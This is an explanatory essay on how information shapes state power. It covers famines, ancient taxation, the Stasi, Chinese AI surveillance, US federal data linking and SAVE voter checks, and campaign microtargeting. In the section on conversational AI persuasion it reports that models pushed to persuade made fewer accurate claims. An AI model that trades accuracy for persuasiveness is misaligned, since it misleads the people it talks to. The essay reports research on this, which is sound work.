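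Moscow's decisions also suggest that accurate information reached it. It cut Ukraine's grain quota several times from the summer of 1932, so it evidently knew the harvest was poor and was able to respond. But it also cut off supplies of manufactured goods to villages that fell behind. In January 1933 Stalin and the head of government, Vyacheslav Molotov, ordered the police to stop peasants leaving Ukraine in search of food. Historians still argue about whether Stalin set out to destroy Ukrainians as a nation, but he very probably knew they were hungry.

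Better data improve a government's decisions only where ignorance was the obstacle. Accurate harvest figures help a planner who wants to feed people, but a planner who wants grain for export, or wants to break a region's resistance, will use the same figures to do that more thoroughly. Amartya Sen's claim that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine involves both information and motive, because a free press tells the government that people are starving and an approaching election gives it a reason to care.

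### What sensors can and cannot observe

Sensors avoid some of these problems because they don't rely on anyone's reports. Satellite images can be used to estimate a harvest within the season, without a village leader's help, and would have shortened the delay that Meng and colleagues blame for so many deaths. AI could also read all 1,412 complaints from that Chinese prefecture in minutes and send them to the province. Even before such tools were common, Weibo posts that named officials and mentioned corruption helped predict whom the central government would later charge, according to research that Pan and Chen cite. Better technology could greatly weaken local officials' control over what their superiors see.

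But Goodhart's point applies to sensors too. If Beijing promoted mayors whose cities grew brighter at night, mayors would install street lamps just to raise the reading. Sensors therefore help most when they measure physical things that are expensive to fake. Altering a number in a report costs little, lighting an empty road costs more, and planting a field of wheat to mislead a sensor costs a great deal.

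People can easily fake their opinions. Camera footage of a rally can show how many people attended, but not how many wanted to be there. Suppose a government trains an AI system to predict discontent from what workers with unpaid wages say online. If 60 of every 100 such workers are furious but only 6 dare to say so, the system will estimate that unpaid wages make about 6% of people angry. Data from ten times as many workers would produce the same wrong estimate with more confidence. More data reduce random errors, as with the searches for London weather, but they don't remove an error that arises because people share a reason to hide their views.

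The political scientist Eddie Yang tested a version of this in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, using data on Chinese censorship. He trained AI models to identify posts that a censor would want to remove. The models were less accurate when the data had been more affected by past censorship and repression, because people had stopped writing the posts the models needed to learn from. Accuracy fell most in a crisis, when people began to say what they thought. Adding more censored data didn't easily solve the problem, but adding text from places without censorship helped, so a dictator's AI may depend on free speech elsewhere.

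Censorship can also distort AI that isn't used for policing. Yang and Margaret Roberts compared language models trained on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese online encyclopedia, with models trained on the Chinese-language Wikipedia. The models trained on Baidu Baike generally associated words such as "democracy" and "freedom" with less flattering adjectives. A ministry that used a model trained on censored text to sort news or letters might mistake its own propaganda for new information.

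In *Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 essay for Foreign Affairs, the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace take this further and argue against the idea that AI favours dictators. They expect machine learning to reinforce what a regime already believes, because the government acts on the predictions and its actions shape the next round of data. For example, if a system rates a town as contented, the government may send no inspectors there. Grievances then go unrecorded, and the town's rating improves. Democracies can make the same mistake but, as Harari argues, have more ways to correct it. The essay does not test its argument, which applies less to things like harvests, where the results expose a bad prediction within months whatever the regime believes. The argument is strongest for predictions of loyalty, because a regime may not discover that these are wrong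 until there is a revolution.

### An AI that learns from beliefs it has shaped

This kind of feedback can occur without fear. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model a society in which people learn from each other and from an AI system that also learns from them. Each person starts with one honest but imprecise observation and gets no further evidence. In every round, people move towards the views of those they listen to and towards the AI's answer. The AI then mixes its previous answer with an average of what people now believe. Eventually everyone agrees. The paper measures how far this consensus is from the average of the original observations, which is the best estimate available.

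Suppose ten people estimate how many weeks a bridge repair will take. Eight belong to one group, and their estimates average 10. The other two belong to a second group, and theirs average 20. The best estimate is 12, which counts all ten people equally and so gives the smaller group 20% of the weight. But people listen mostly to their own group, so the eight hear one another's opinions many times over. If two people in the same group are ten times as likely to talk as two from different groups, the smaller group has only 8% of the weight in the model, and the consensus is 10.8. If an AI takes 98% of its training data from the larger group, the smaller group's weight can fall to about 5%, and the consensus to 10.5.

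An AI with fair training data might do better or worse than conversation alone. In the next table, the AI gives the two their proper 20% share in training. It replaces 90% of its answer each round when it updates quickly and 10% when it updates slowly.

| Weight people give to the AI | Consensus, AI updates quickly | Consensus, AI updates slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives it 20% | 11.3 | 11.7 |
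| The eight give it 2%, the two give it 90% | 10.6 | 11.0 |

In the top row, the result improves on 10.8 whether the AI updates quickly or slowly. In the bottom row, the AI makes the consensus worse when it updates quickly, because the two have largely replaced their own view with the AI's, and the AI mostly repeats what the group of eight currently thinks. When it updates slowly, it retains more of what people believed before they influenced each other.

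Acemoglu and colleagues' main theorem covers a developer who doesn't know exactly how divided a society is or how much each group will rely on the AI. They prove that if the AI updates faster than a certain speed, no range of training weights improves on conversation alone in all the cases they consider, but below that speed some range does. The weights still have to be well chosen, because a slow AI with bad weights keeps its original bias for longer. Giving a minority extra weight helps when the groups are moderately separate, but it can overcorrect when they mix freely and can backfire when they hardly talk.

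They then compare one global AI with several local ones. Suppose fishermen know about the harbour and nurses know about the hospital. A local system for each subject, trained on the people who know it first-hand, brings everyone closer to the truth on both subjects than having no AI. Replacing the two with a single global system makes people's beliefs about at least one subject less accurate, because a system that gives more weight to fishermen must give less to nurses.

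This result supports Hayek's preference for local knowledge, but it depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The local systems learn from the right people by design, and those people rely on them more than outsiders do. The global system has to use the same weights for every subject. A real AI system might learn to give more weight to fishermen on tides and to nurses on wards, in which case the result wouldn't apply to it. The model also assumes that people never check their beliefs against the world, whereas real residents would notice when the bridge opened.

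All of this is theory, with no data on real AI systems. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest experiments that change an AI's training weights. Researchers could ask people to estimate quantities with known answers, record their estimates before they see any AI output, and then let them talk to each other and to an AI that retrains on their latest views. Some groups, chosen at random, would get an AI that retrains every round, and the others would get one that retrains every tenth round. If the theory is right, the AIs that retrain every round should do worst where a minority with good information relies on them heavily.

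Outside the laboratory, a study would need dated records of an AI model's answers to local questions whose true answers later became known. It would also need an estimate of how much of each new version's training text came from people who had used the previous version. AI developers are best placed to make that estimate because they hold the training data and the usage logs.

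## What rulers gain from information about their subjects

A ruler who learns the truth about his subjects may use it only to tax them more heavily or to find his opponents, and govern them no better than before. The first states are an early test of this, because they depended on grain and had to judge how much each farmer could hand over.

### Harvests that officials could judge

A landlord who receives a poor harvest can't easily tell whether the weather or the farmer was to blame. In ancient Egypt, officials could estimate how good the harvest should have been from how high the Nile had flooded. Mayshar, Moav and Neeman (2017) argue in *Geography, Transparency, and Institutions* that this helped make Egypt's central government strong. In their model, the state can make a farmer work hard either by letting him keep more of a good harvest or by threatening to evict him if he delivers a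 bad harvest in what looks like a good year.

Suppose a field yields 100 sacks of grain if the farmer works hard and the year is good, and 40 sacks otherwise. Four years in five are good. The farmer's family needs 30 sacks to get through a year of hard work, or 20 if he takes it easy. The state takes the rest, apart from any bonus it leaves him. Each eviction costs the state 100 sacks, because it has to find and train a new tenant. (The table also assumes that the farmer values next year's income at 90% of this year's.)

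| How often officials judge the year correctly | Does the state use evictions? | Farmer's average bonus (sacks) | State's average income (sacks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 10.0 | 48.0 |
| 70% | Yes | 2.3 | 49.7 |
| 90% | Yes | 1.5 | 54.5 |
| 100% | Yes | 1.2 | 56.8 |

At 60% accuracy, an eviction policy would remove a hard-working farmer in 8% of years. That would cost the state more than it saved, so the state leaves him on his land and pays him a bonus to work. He ends up with something like a right to the land, although nobody set out to protect him. As officials get better at judging each year's conditions, the state replaces most of the bonus with the threat of eviction. The average harvest is 88 sacks in every row of the table, so the information makes the state richer without making the land more productive.

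Mayshar and colleagues apply the same reasoning to kings and governors. The pharaoh could tell from the Nile's flood what to expect from every province, so his governors couldn't keep much for themselves. In southern Mesopotamia, city elites could judge the fields around them but a distant king couldn't, and the cities repeatedly resisted attempts to unify them. In northern Mesopotamia, where even local elites had trouble judging a harvest, states were weak and farmers owned land. Imperial China got a result similar to Egypt's by moving officials to a new province before they knew the old one well enough to become independent.

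With so few regions to compare, other explanations are possible. Egypt, for example, also had deserts on both sides and a single river that could carry soldiers to any village. Mayshar and colleagues cite more precise evidence from a study of mining areas in Congo by the economist Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra. When the price of coltan rose, a single armed group tended to take control of the mines and fighting between rivals stopped. Coltan ore is bulky, so whoever controls a mine can see how much comes out and tax it. A rise in the price of gold, which miners can easily hide, had no such effect.

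### Rulers who had to ask

The political scientist David Stasavage uses the same problem to explain why so many early societies had a form of democracy, with councils that governed alongside a chief or king. A ruler who can't tell what people produce may have to ask them, and they have little reason to cooperate unless they get a say in return.

Ahmed and Stasavage (2020), in *Origins of Early Democracy*, tested this on a standard anthropological sample of the world's cultures. For each society, they measured how much potential crop yields varied across nine neighbouring squares of land. If yields differ a lot over a short distance, a tax collector who has inspected one field learns little about the next. About 60% of the societies had a council. Societies with twice the local variation in yields were about 4 percentage points more likely to have one, according to the *Origins of Early Democracy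 Appendix*.

Varied land also differs from uniform land in other ways, such as often being hilly and therefore hard to conquer. The estimate changed little when Ahmed and Stasavage allowed for rugged terrain, rainfall and large rivers. It also fell only slightly when they compared societies with the same main crop, but this comparison included fewer societies, which made the estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Their best check uses the exchange of crops between continents after 1492, when new crops such as maize and potatoes changed how much yields varied from place to place for reasons unrelated to local politics. Councils were more common where this variation had increased more.

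The link was strongest in the eastern Americas and did not appear in Africa or in the west of North America. Ahmed and Stasavage say their theory predicts such differences, since a ruler needs consent only from people who could rebel or leave. They may be right, but this explanation also makes the theory harder to refute.

Benati, Guerriero and Zaina (2022), in *The Origins of Political Institutions and Property Rights*, offer the most direct challenge. They followed 44 Mesopotamian states at fifty-year intervals from 3050 to 1750 BC. Vineyards are especially hard for an outsider to judge. As vines spread, farmers gained stronger rights to their land, as Mayshar and colleagues would expect, but rulers did not share power more widely. Rulers shared more power when colder growing seasons made farming less rewarding and they had to work harder to win cooperation. The study covers only one region,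 and Benati and colleagues had to score institutions from clay tablets and excavations, but comparing each state with itself over time rules out fixed differences between places as an explanation.

Other researchers question what the comparisons measure. Carugati, in *Origins of early democracy*, objects that the presence of a council is weak evidence of who sat on it or what it could decide. In a 2026 comparison of 31 premodern societies, large populations did not always have autocratic rulers, and Independent Media Institute's *Scale raises the ceiling but fiscal foundations determine whether autocracy or democracy* (2026) emphasises how rulers raised their money instead. This explanation overlaps with Stasavage's, because a king who owns a silver mine doesn't need to know what farmers grow or get their consent.

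States may also have begun as a way to cooperate. Robert Allen, Mattia Bertazzini and Leander Heldring found that states in Mesopotamia were more likely to form where a river had shifted away and people needed large canals (AEA Research Highlights, 2023). If so, some farmers may have put up with officials who measured their fields because the same officials brought them water.

### Surnames, maps and lists

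Later rulers could make their subjects easier to observe instead of relying on geography. The political scientist James C. Scott called this "legibility" in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Villagers may know who everyone is and who may graze which field, but an official from the capital can't use that knowledge until someone puts it into a standard form. In 1849, for example, the Spanish governor of the Philippines ordered people to take permanent surnames from a printed catalogue, which let tax collectors and police match a person across lists. Maps of landholdings recorded fields in a standard form, and censuses did the same for households.

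These simplifications can be crude. France taxed houses by counting their doors and windows, which an inspector could do from the street. People responded by building houses with fewer openings, and Scott writes that this harmed their health for more than a century. The state still gained from the information because the tax raised money.

Lists can also do far worse damage when a new government inherits them. In May 1941, under German occupation, Amsterdam's statistics office mapped where the city's Jews lived, with one dot for every ten Jewish residents. It could do this because the Netherlands already had an excellent population register that recorded religion. The Germans and their collaborators murdered about three-quarters of Dutch Jews, a much higher share than in France or Belgium. The register was only one reason for this. The Netherlands also had a harsher occupation government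 and few places to hide.

But people without records suffer too. A girl with no birth certificate may be unable to prove she is too young to marry, and a family that appears on no list may miss a vaccination campaign or a food ration. Scott himself cites the American Centers for Disease Control, which used hospital reports to detect AIDS and Legionnaires' disease before any single doctor could have seen a pattern. Land registers let a government tax a farmer, but they also give the farmer evidence in court if a richer neighbour moves the fence.

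Scott blamed disasters on the combination of legible subjects, planners with great confidence in their own designs, a state willing to use force and a society too weak to resist. A census is therefore much less dangerous in a country where citizens can sue the census office.

### What the Stasi's informers left behind

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, collected information that no census records. In the 1980s it had about 85,000 employees and 142,000 unofficial informers, who kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on colleagues, neighbours and friends. It often punished people quietly. A student it suspected might be rejected by every university, and a worker might never get promoted.

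Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, compared people who had lived in neighbouring East German counties on opposite sides of a district border. They did this because simply comparing heavily and lightly watched places would be misleading, as the Stasi may have recruited more informers where it expected trouble. East Germany was extremely centralised, but each of the Stasi's district offices decided for itself how to watch its territory. The data came from a West German household survey that added East Germans in June 1990 and followed them even if they moved.

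After reunification, people from East German counties that had had more informers trusted strangers less, were more inclined to retaliate when wronged and took less interest in politics. The estimated effect of one standard deviation more informers, or about one extra for every 700 people, was €84 less in monthly earnings and 1.4 percentage points more time unemployed.

A district with a zealous Stasi office may also have had zealous party officials who interfered more in schools and factories, and their influence could be mistaken for that of informers. Several facts make this less likely to explain all the results. Districts could not make laws, and reunified Germany abolished the districts. The effects were larger at borders that cut through an old province, where people on both sides had the same traditions. IZA's *The Long Shadow of Stasi Spying* summarises an earlier version of the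 study, which used figures from the 1920s and 1930s to show that the Stasi had not put more informers in places that were traditionally more liberal or productive. Still, the Stasi did more of everything, including making arrests, where it had more informers, so the estimates cover all its activity in a county.

The informers clearly harmed East Germans, but they may still have been useful to the Stasi. People who distrust their neighbours find it hard to organise either a business or a protest. The survey covered East Germans only after the Berlin Wall fell, so it can't show whether heavily watched counties had been easier to control.

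### Why the files did not save East Germany

In June 1989 the Stasi reported that East Germany had about 160 opposition groups with roughly 2,500 active members. It knew these people well and had informers in many of their groups. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and most had never belonged to an opposition group.

The economist Timur Kuran explained in *Now Out of Never* (1991) why even a good file on each person may not predict a revolution. In a group of 100 people who all dislike the government, suppose the first will protest whatever happens, the second will join if one other person is protesting, the third if two are, and so on. All 100 end up in the street. But if the second person needs two others instead of one, the first protests alone. A secret police force that misjudged only the second person could therefore expect one protester when there will be 100.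 People may not know how many others would have to protest before they joined, in which case an informer can't report it.

East Germany's leaders also had problems that better information about their subjects would not have solved. Soviet tanks had saved them from an uprising in 1953, but in 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev kept his troops in their barracks. Some 2.7 million people had left the country before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and in September 1989 Hungary let East Germans leave again by opening its border with Austria. Gerhard Schürer, the head of the planning commission, warned in October that the government would have to cut living standards by 25% to 30% just to stop foreign debt from growing. In Leipzig, thousands of police, soldiers and militiamen stood ready on 9 October, but no clear order came from Berlin and local commanders held them back. Surveillance had helped the regime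 stop small groups from growing, but it was much less useful once a crowd had formed and someone had to decide whether to shoot.

### Arrests instead of clinics

Digital surveillance can identify individuals without informers everywhere. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that this changes how a dictator spends money. Suppose that ten of a town's 1,000 residents would organise a protest, and that the rest would join unless the government spent £20 a head on services such as clinics. Keeping everyone content costs £20,000, and detaining one person costs £500. If the police have to detain 100 suspects to be sure of catching the ten organisers, arrests cost £50,000 and clinics are cheaper. If surveillance narrows the list to twelve suspects, arrests cost £6,000, and the government has less reason to build clinics.

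Xu tested this with China's Golden Shield Project, which gave local police population databases, internet monitoring and identity checks at hotels and stations. If a known petitioner buys a train ticket to Beijing, for example, the system alerts her local police, who can stop her before she complains to the central government. About 40 prefectures had finished the first phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Xu compared changes in spending between counties in the early prefectures and counties in the later ones. Security spending rose 11.6% more in the early group by his main method, and 3.6% or 6.9% more by two other methods. Spending on welfare and agriculture still grew in the early group, but more slowly than in the later one.

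These figures have two weaknesses. Xu identified the early prefectures from awards that the police ministry gave for excellent work, and an eager police force might have spent more anyway. Part of the extra money may also have paid to run the new system. His second test avoids the second problem by counting political prisoners. Between 2008 and 2012, about 660 counties received street cameras in three waves. They then held about 0.1 more political prisoners per county each year than other counties, a large difference when the average was 0.13. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and the result held when Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang were excluded. But the prisoner list comes from an American congressional commission, so it includes only cases that people outside China learned about.

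By 2017 the difference had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most of the dissidents, or that people had learned to hide. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) finds a similar pattern in everyday behaviour. Surveillance made Chinese citizens more likely to follow rules, but the effect faded as they got used to being watched and reconsidered the risk of breaking the rules.

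### Facial recognition and the next protest

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied whether facial recognition helps to prevent protests. They matched 9,267 news reports of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of local government purchases. A rise of one standard deviation in a prefecture's unrest led its police to buy about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter.

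This makes it hard to measure the effect on later protests, because the police buy most where they expect trouble. The researchers therefore used the weather, which the police cannot control. Some weather makes protests more likely on days when there is unrest elsewhere in the country. Such weather increased unrest by about a quarter less in prefectures where the police had one standard deviation more facial recognition, though the true reduction could be anything from almost nothing to about half. The reduction was larger where the police had bought both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no clear difference, which suggests that the police needed software to make use of the pictures.

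Although the weather varied at random, purchases of facial recognition did not, and a police force that buys it may also recruit more informers or settle more complaints with cash. Beraja and colleagues found no clear sign that AI purchases by bodies such as schools and hospitals had the same effect, so a general enthusiasm for technology doesn't explain the result. Because the study counts reported unrest, the result could also arise if a stronger police force frightened reporters as well as protesters. But the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors would probably treat differently, so underreporting is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

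The purchases also helped the firms that sold the software. Within two years of winning its first police contract after local unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, many of them for commercial customers. It also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and AI can strengthen each other, because spending on repression funds better software and the software makes repression easier. They don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

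### When software can read every file

The Stasi left more than 100 kilometres of files, but its officers could not have read everything its subjects wrote. Suppose 10 million people each write 1,000 words a day in messages and posts. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours can read 120,000 words, so reading everything would take about 83,000 people, nearly as many as the Stasi employed. A small language model could process the same text for about $1,300 a day at 2025 prices of around 10 cents per million tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word).

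People are already building such tools. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts whose users sought help with a system for monitoring social media. The users claimed that the system sent Chinese security services reports of protests in Western countries. A month later the news site TechCrunch described a leaked collection of 133,000 text samples for a language model that flags sensitive posts. The samples included complaints about rural poverty and about police who extorted money from businesses. A list of banned words would often miss such complaints. These cases show what the tools are for, but not how well they work or whether they prevent protests.

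When models do the reading, a ruler can run short of people to act on the results. Suppose that 1,000 of those 10 million people are organising protests, and that a model correctly flags 90% of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. Its list will contain about 900 people who are organising protests and 100,000 who are not. A second model could check the list, but the same sarcastic joke might fool both. A ruler might be willing to punish everyone on the list, but people would then have less reason to keep quiet, because doing so would no longer keep them safe. Egypt's officials would have faced the same problem if they had evicted farmers after misjudging the flood. Models also cannot read what frightened people have stopped writing, as Yang's research on censorship found.

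Facial recognition has already reduced the need for some officers. In the prefectures that Beraja and colleagues studied, police forces hired fewer people in the year after buying it, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. But patrol officers may ignore an alert or invent a report. In research described in the Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026), Han Zhang argues that a government can also use digital tools to watch its own police and neighbourhood wardens. This would make local agents harder to corrupt and easier to discipline. Even a ruler who can track every officer needs enough of them to obey when 70,000 people are in the street, unless machines can do the officers' work.

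## Government databases, campaigns and information gatekeepers in democracies

A democratic government may keep files as detailed as an autocrat's, but judges can order it to stop using them and voters can remove it from office. Pooled data could still concentrate power in three ways. A president's officials could use linked records without anyone else's cooperation, a party could use personal data to win votes that its rivals can't, and a few firms could decide what most citizens learn about politics.

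### From a data center to the Privacy Act

In 1965 a committee of social scientists asked the American government to build a national data center. Twenty agencies held more than 600 major data sets on about 100 million punch cards and 30,000 computer tapes, and researchers often couldn't find out what data existed. *Statistical Déjà Vu* (Kraus, 2013) describes how this plan for a research service turned into a national scandal. The center would be useful mainly because it could match records from different agencies, which required knowing which records belonged to the same person.

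At hearings in 1966, supporters of a proposed federal statistical center couldn't explain how it would differ from a system for compiling dossiers. Cornelius Gallagher, who chaired the House hearings, accepted that nobody intended to compile dossiers, but he worried about what "an innocent statistical center could turn into" over the years. The writer Vance Packard guessed that an American Big Brother would be "a relentless bureaucrat obsessed with efficiency" rather than someone greedy for power. The government never built the center. But a Senate survey found that agencies already held more than three billion records on individuals, so people remained worried, and after Watergate Congress passed the Privacy Act of 1974.

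Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia sets out the Privacy Act's rules in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026). An agency needs a person's consent to give their record to another agency, unless a listed exception applies. One exception is a "routine use", which must be compatible with the reason for collecting the record. Agencies must announce new routine uses and allow 30 days for comments. People can see and correct their own files. A 1988 amendment requires a written agreement before agencies match records by computer, and states that it does not authorise a national data bank.

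Keeping records apart limits what any one official can do. Suppose an official wants to hurt a journalist. The tax office has records of his income, the health department has his prescriptions and the border agency has his travel history. If each agency controls its own files, she has to persuade people in all three, and any of them might refuse, tell a newspaper or leave a paper trail for a judge. If a single login opens all the files, she can search them without anyone's help. But separation also hinders honest work. A pension office may go on paying a dead man for years because nobody has told it that he died.

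### What the Trump administration linked

On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed an order against "information silos". According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), he directed agency heads to give federal officials full and prompt access to unclassified records to find waste, fraud and abuse. He also demanded data from every state programme that receives federal money. Five days later he ordered agencies to help states check whether registered voters were citizens.

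Schwartz and Trujillo (2026), in *Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation*, divide the consolidation into three waves. They work for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes it. The first wave came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that had begun asking for agencies' records before the March orders. Lower courts tried to stop it, but the Supreme Court let it see Social Security records in June 2025, and two months later an appeals court lifted a block on education and personnel records, according to Truthout's *Federal Court Allows DOGE Access to Sensitive Data on Millions of Americans*.

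In the second wave, agencies passed records to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). ICE asked the tax service for the last known addresses of up to 1.28 million people and received 47,289. The law required ICE to supply an address for each person first, but the tax service's procedure accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it was not a real postcode. The practice was blocked after ICE had received the addresses. The Straits Times' *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (2026) reports that an appeals court kept the block in place on 8 September 2026.

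The third wave concerned voters and relied mainly on a system called SAVE. Congress ordered such a system in 1986 so that benefit offices could check an immigrant's status. Users had to look people up one at a time by immigration number, so they could rarely search for anyone born in the United States. In May 2025 the Department of Homeland Security linked SAVE to Social Security's records, which cover most Americans, and let states upload their entire voter rolls.

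Sooknanan ruled in June 2026 that the new version violated both the Privacy Act and the Social Security Act. On 25 September the Supreme Court let the government use it again, with three justices dissenting. The order in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) lasts until the appeal and any further review are over, so the legal question remains open.

Other disputes continue. The government has sued 30 states and the District of Columbia for their voter rolls, according to CREW's *The Trump admin wants to put your private data in one place*. *HHS Seeks To End Suit Over Aid Recipient Data Sharing* (Lee, 2026) reports that the health department asked a judge in November 2026 to end a suit over its sharing of aid recipients' data. *SupCo greenlights national citizenship database ahead of midterms* (Reichmann) describes a separate "data lake" at the immigration service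 that holds Social Security numbers, biometric data, and tax and medical records. Congress has mostly left the matter to the courts. Democratic senators proposed a stronger Privacy Act in 2025, but it has not become law.

### Is the link worth having?

*Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court*, filed by the government's lawyer, Sauer (2026), argues that the old SAVE was close to useless for checking voters. States often don't know a person's immigration number, and citizens by birth don't have one. Five states had sued because the system couldn't answer most of their questions. The new version handled more than a million requests a day. Sauer also cites a 1996 law that requires the department to answer states' questions about a person's citizenship. The general case about fraud is also strong, since the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government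 for Congress, estimated in 2024 that fraud costs the federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year.

The critics' best evidence is about errors. An immigrant who gets a Social Security number and later becomes a citizen doesn't have to tell Social Security, so its file may list her as a foreigner for decades. That does no harm while the file serves its original purpose, but it matters once another agency uses the file to check voters. Internal documents from July and September 2025 show that within months of launching the new SAVE, the Department of Homeland Security knew that flaws in the citizenship data could produce false results, but it kept the system running.

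Texas Public Radio's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports that the system, SAVE, checked more than 65 million voters and flagged 28,635 as possible non-citizens, or about one in 2,300. In Texas it flagged 2,724 of 18 million. Counties gave these people 30 days to prove their citizenship and removed anyone who didn't reply. About 20% later turned out to be citizens and got their registration back, while the state referred 117 for investigation of possible illegal voting. The other 2,000 or so may be non-citizens who never voted or citizens who didn't reply. So at least 20% of the people flagged in Texas were citizens, and if that rate held everywhere, SAVE would have flagged about 5,700 citizens.

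Both sides can use these numbers. The system flags too few people to be a mass purge, but it also found very few possible non-citizens for such a large search. I find Sauer's reply to the complaint about errors the least reassuring part of his case. He says that SAVE never declares anyone a non-citizen, but only reports that it couldn't confirm their citizenship and leaves the state to decide what to do.

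 A woman could lose her registration under this arrangement although no official, federal or local, had ever decided that she wasn't a citizen.

In its policy paper *Data Consolidation* (2025), the ACLU grants that sharing records can bring benefits but warns that linked files would expand surveillance under future presidents of either party. Staff can also misuse or lose the data. A former Social Security official alleged that DOGE staff copied a database of Social Security number holders to a cloud server without the usual security, according to FedScoop's *SSA sued by watchdog over nonresponses to DOGE-related FOIA requests*.

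The ACLU would rather build on pilot projects. In one good example, Congress gave the Treasury temporary access to Social Security's full list of deaths, and the Treasury stopped or recovered $31 million in payments in the first five months. This access is useful for checking whether someone has died, but for little else. The government can get the benefits of catching fraud without giving the same people access to every file.

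### How Estonia links its records

Estonia links far more of its records than the United States does, but it has no central database. Since 2001 its agencies have kept their own files and requested information from each other through an encrypted system called X-Road. A police officer who stops a car can check whether the driver's licence is valid without copying the licensing agency's records. The system logs each request, and for many of their files, citizens can see online which institutions have looked at them. An official who looks without a good reason risks punishment.

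Logs work only if somebody outside the agency reads them and can act, and they don't determine which questions an agency should be allowed to ask. In 2025 Estonia's president, Alar Karis, refused to sign a law that would have let the country's financial intelligence unit pool records to search for suspicious patterns. Estonia therefore relies, much as the Privacy Act does, on a person outside the agency with the power to say no, and its technology makes that person's job easier by leaving evidence.

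### What personal data add to a campaign

Experiments give little support to the idea that a campaign with enough data could steer an election. Many people drew that conclusion in 2018, when it emerged that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. That year the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns. Their best estimate of the effect of canvassing, letters and advertising on whom people choose in a general election was zero.

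Targeting might still help a campaign that has found a message that works. Ben Tappin and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023). They tried out adverts on one set of people, used machine learning to predict which advert would work best on whom, and then showed the chosen adverts to others. Targeting beat the alternatives by 70% or more on average, but mainly on one of the two issues tested. Using more than one fact about each person brought no further gain, and a campaign doesn't need a vast database to learn one fact about each voter, such as her party.

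Language models can write a new message for each person instead of choosing from a list. In a 2024 study of 8,587 people, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had GPT-4 do this, and the tailored messages were no more persuasive than its best general message.

Conversation is more persuasive than any of these. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 AI models, then measured how far the participants' agreement with a statement moved on a 0-to-100 scale.

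| What the researchers changed | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|
| Gave the model personal data | About 0.4 points more |
| Used ten times the computing power in training | About 1.6 points more |
| Used a conversation instead of one written message | About 3 points more, or 41% to 52% |
| Told the model to use lots of facts and evidence | 27% more than a basic instruction |
| Trained the model specifically to persuade | Up to 51% more |

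Of the methods tested, using personal data did the least to make models more persuasive. One likely reason is that people reveal their views as they talk, so data bought in advance adds little. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

A smaller study by Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) points the other way. In it, 900 people debated either a person or GPT-4. GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than human debaters when it had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, but without them its advantage was small enough to be chance. The larger study is the better guide to the size of the effect because it compared the same models with and without personal data across hundreds of issues.

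Chatbots can also move people's views of candidates. Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters almost 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. The shifts were around 10 points in Canada and Poland. But the participants in all these studies had agreed to talk. A real campaign has to get strangers to chat with its software for ten minutes, and personal data may be more useful for finding people willing to do that than for persuading them.

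### Do two campaigns with the same data cancel out?

If two parties each have chatbots talk to 100,000 of the other's supporters, and 3% of them switch, each party wins 3,000 votes and loses 3,000. The table shows what happens if one party then gains an advantage, assuming personal data makes a chatbot 5% more persuasive, which is roughly what the British study implies.

| The party's advantage | Votes won | Votes lost | Change in its lead |
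|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Personal data | 3,150 | 3,000 | 300 |
| A model trained to persuade | 4,500 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Money for twice as many conversations | 6,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |

When rival campaigns have equal data, their advantages cancel out, and unequal data matter less than unequal money or models. Both main American parties already keep files on nearly every voter, so a large gap between them is unlikely, but a new party or an independent candidate has no such file. Equal data also don't help voters who have heard inaccurate claims from both sides.

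Opponents would find the gap much harder to close if a governing party could use the state's own records, which they can't buy. FedScoop reports that, according to a Justice Department court filing, DOGE staff coordinated with an advocacy group that was looking for "evidence of voter fraud". That is much less than running a campaign from government files, but it shows why rules on agencies' records also protect elections.

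### Firms that choose what people read

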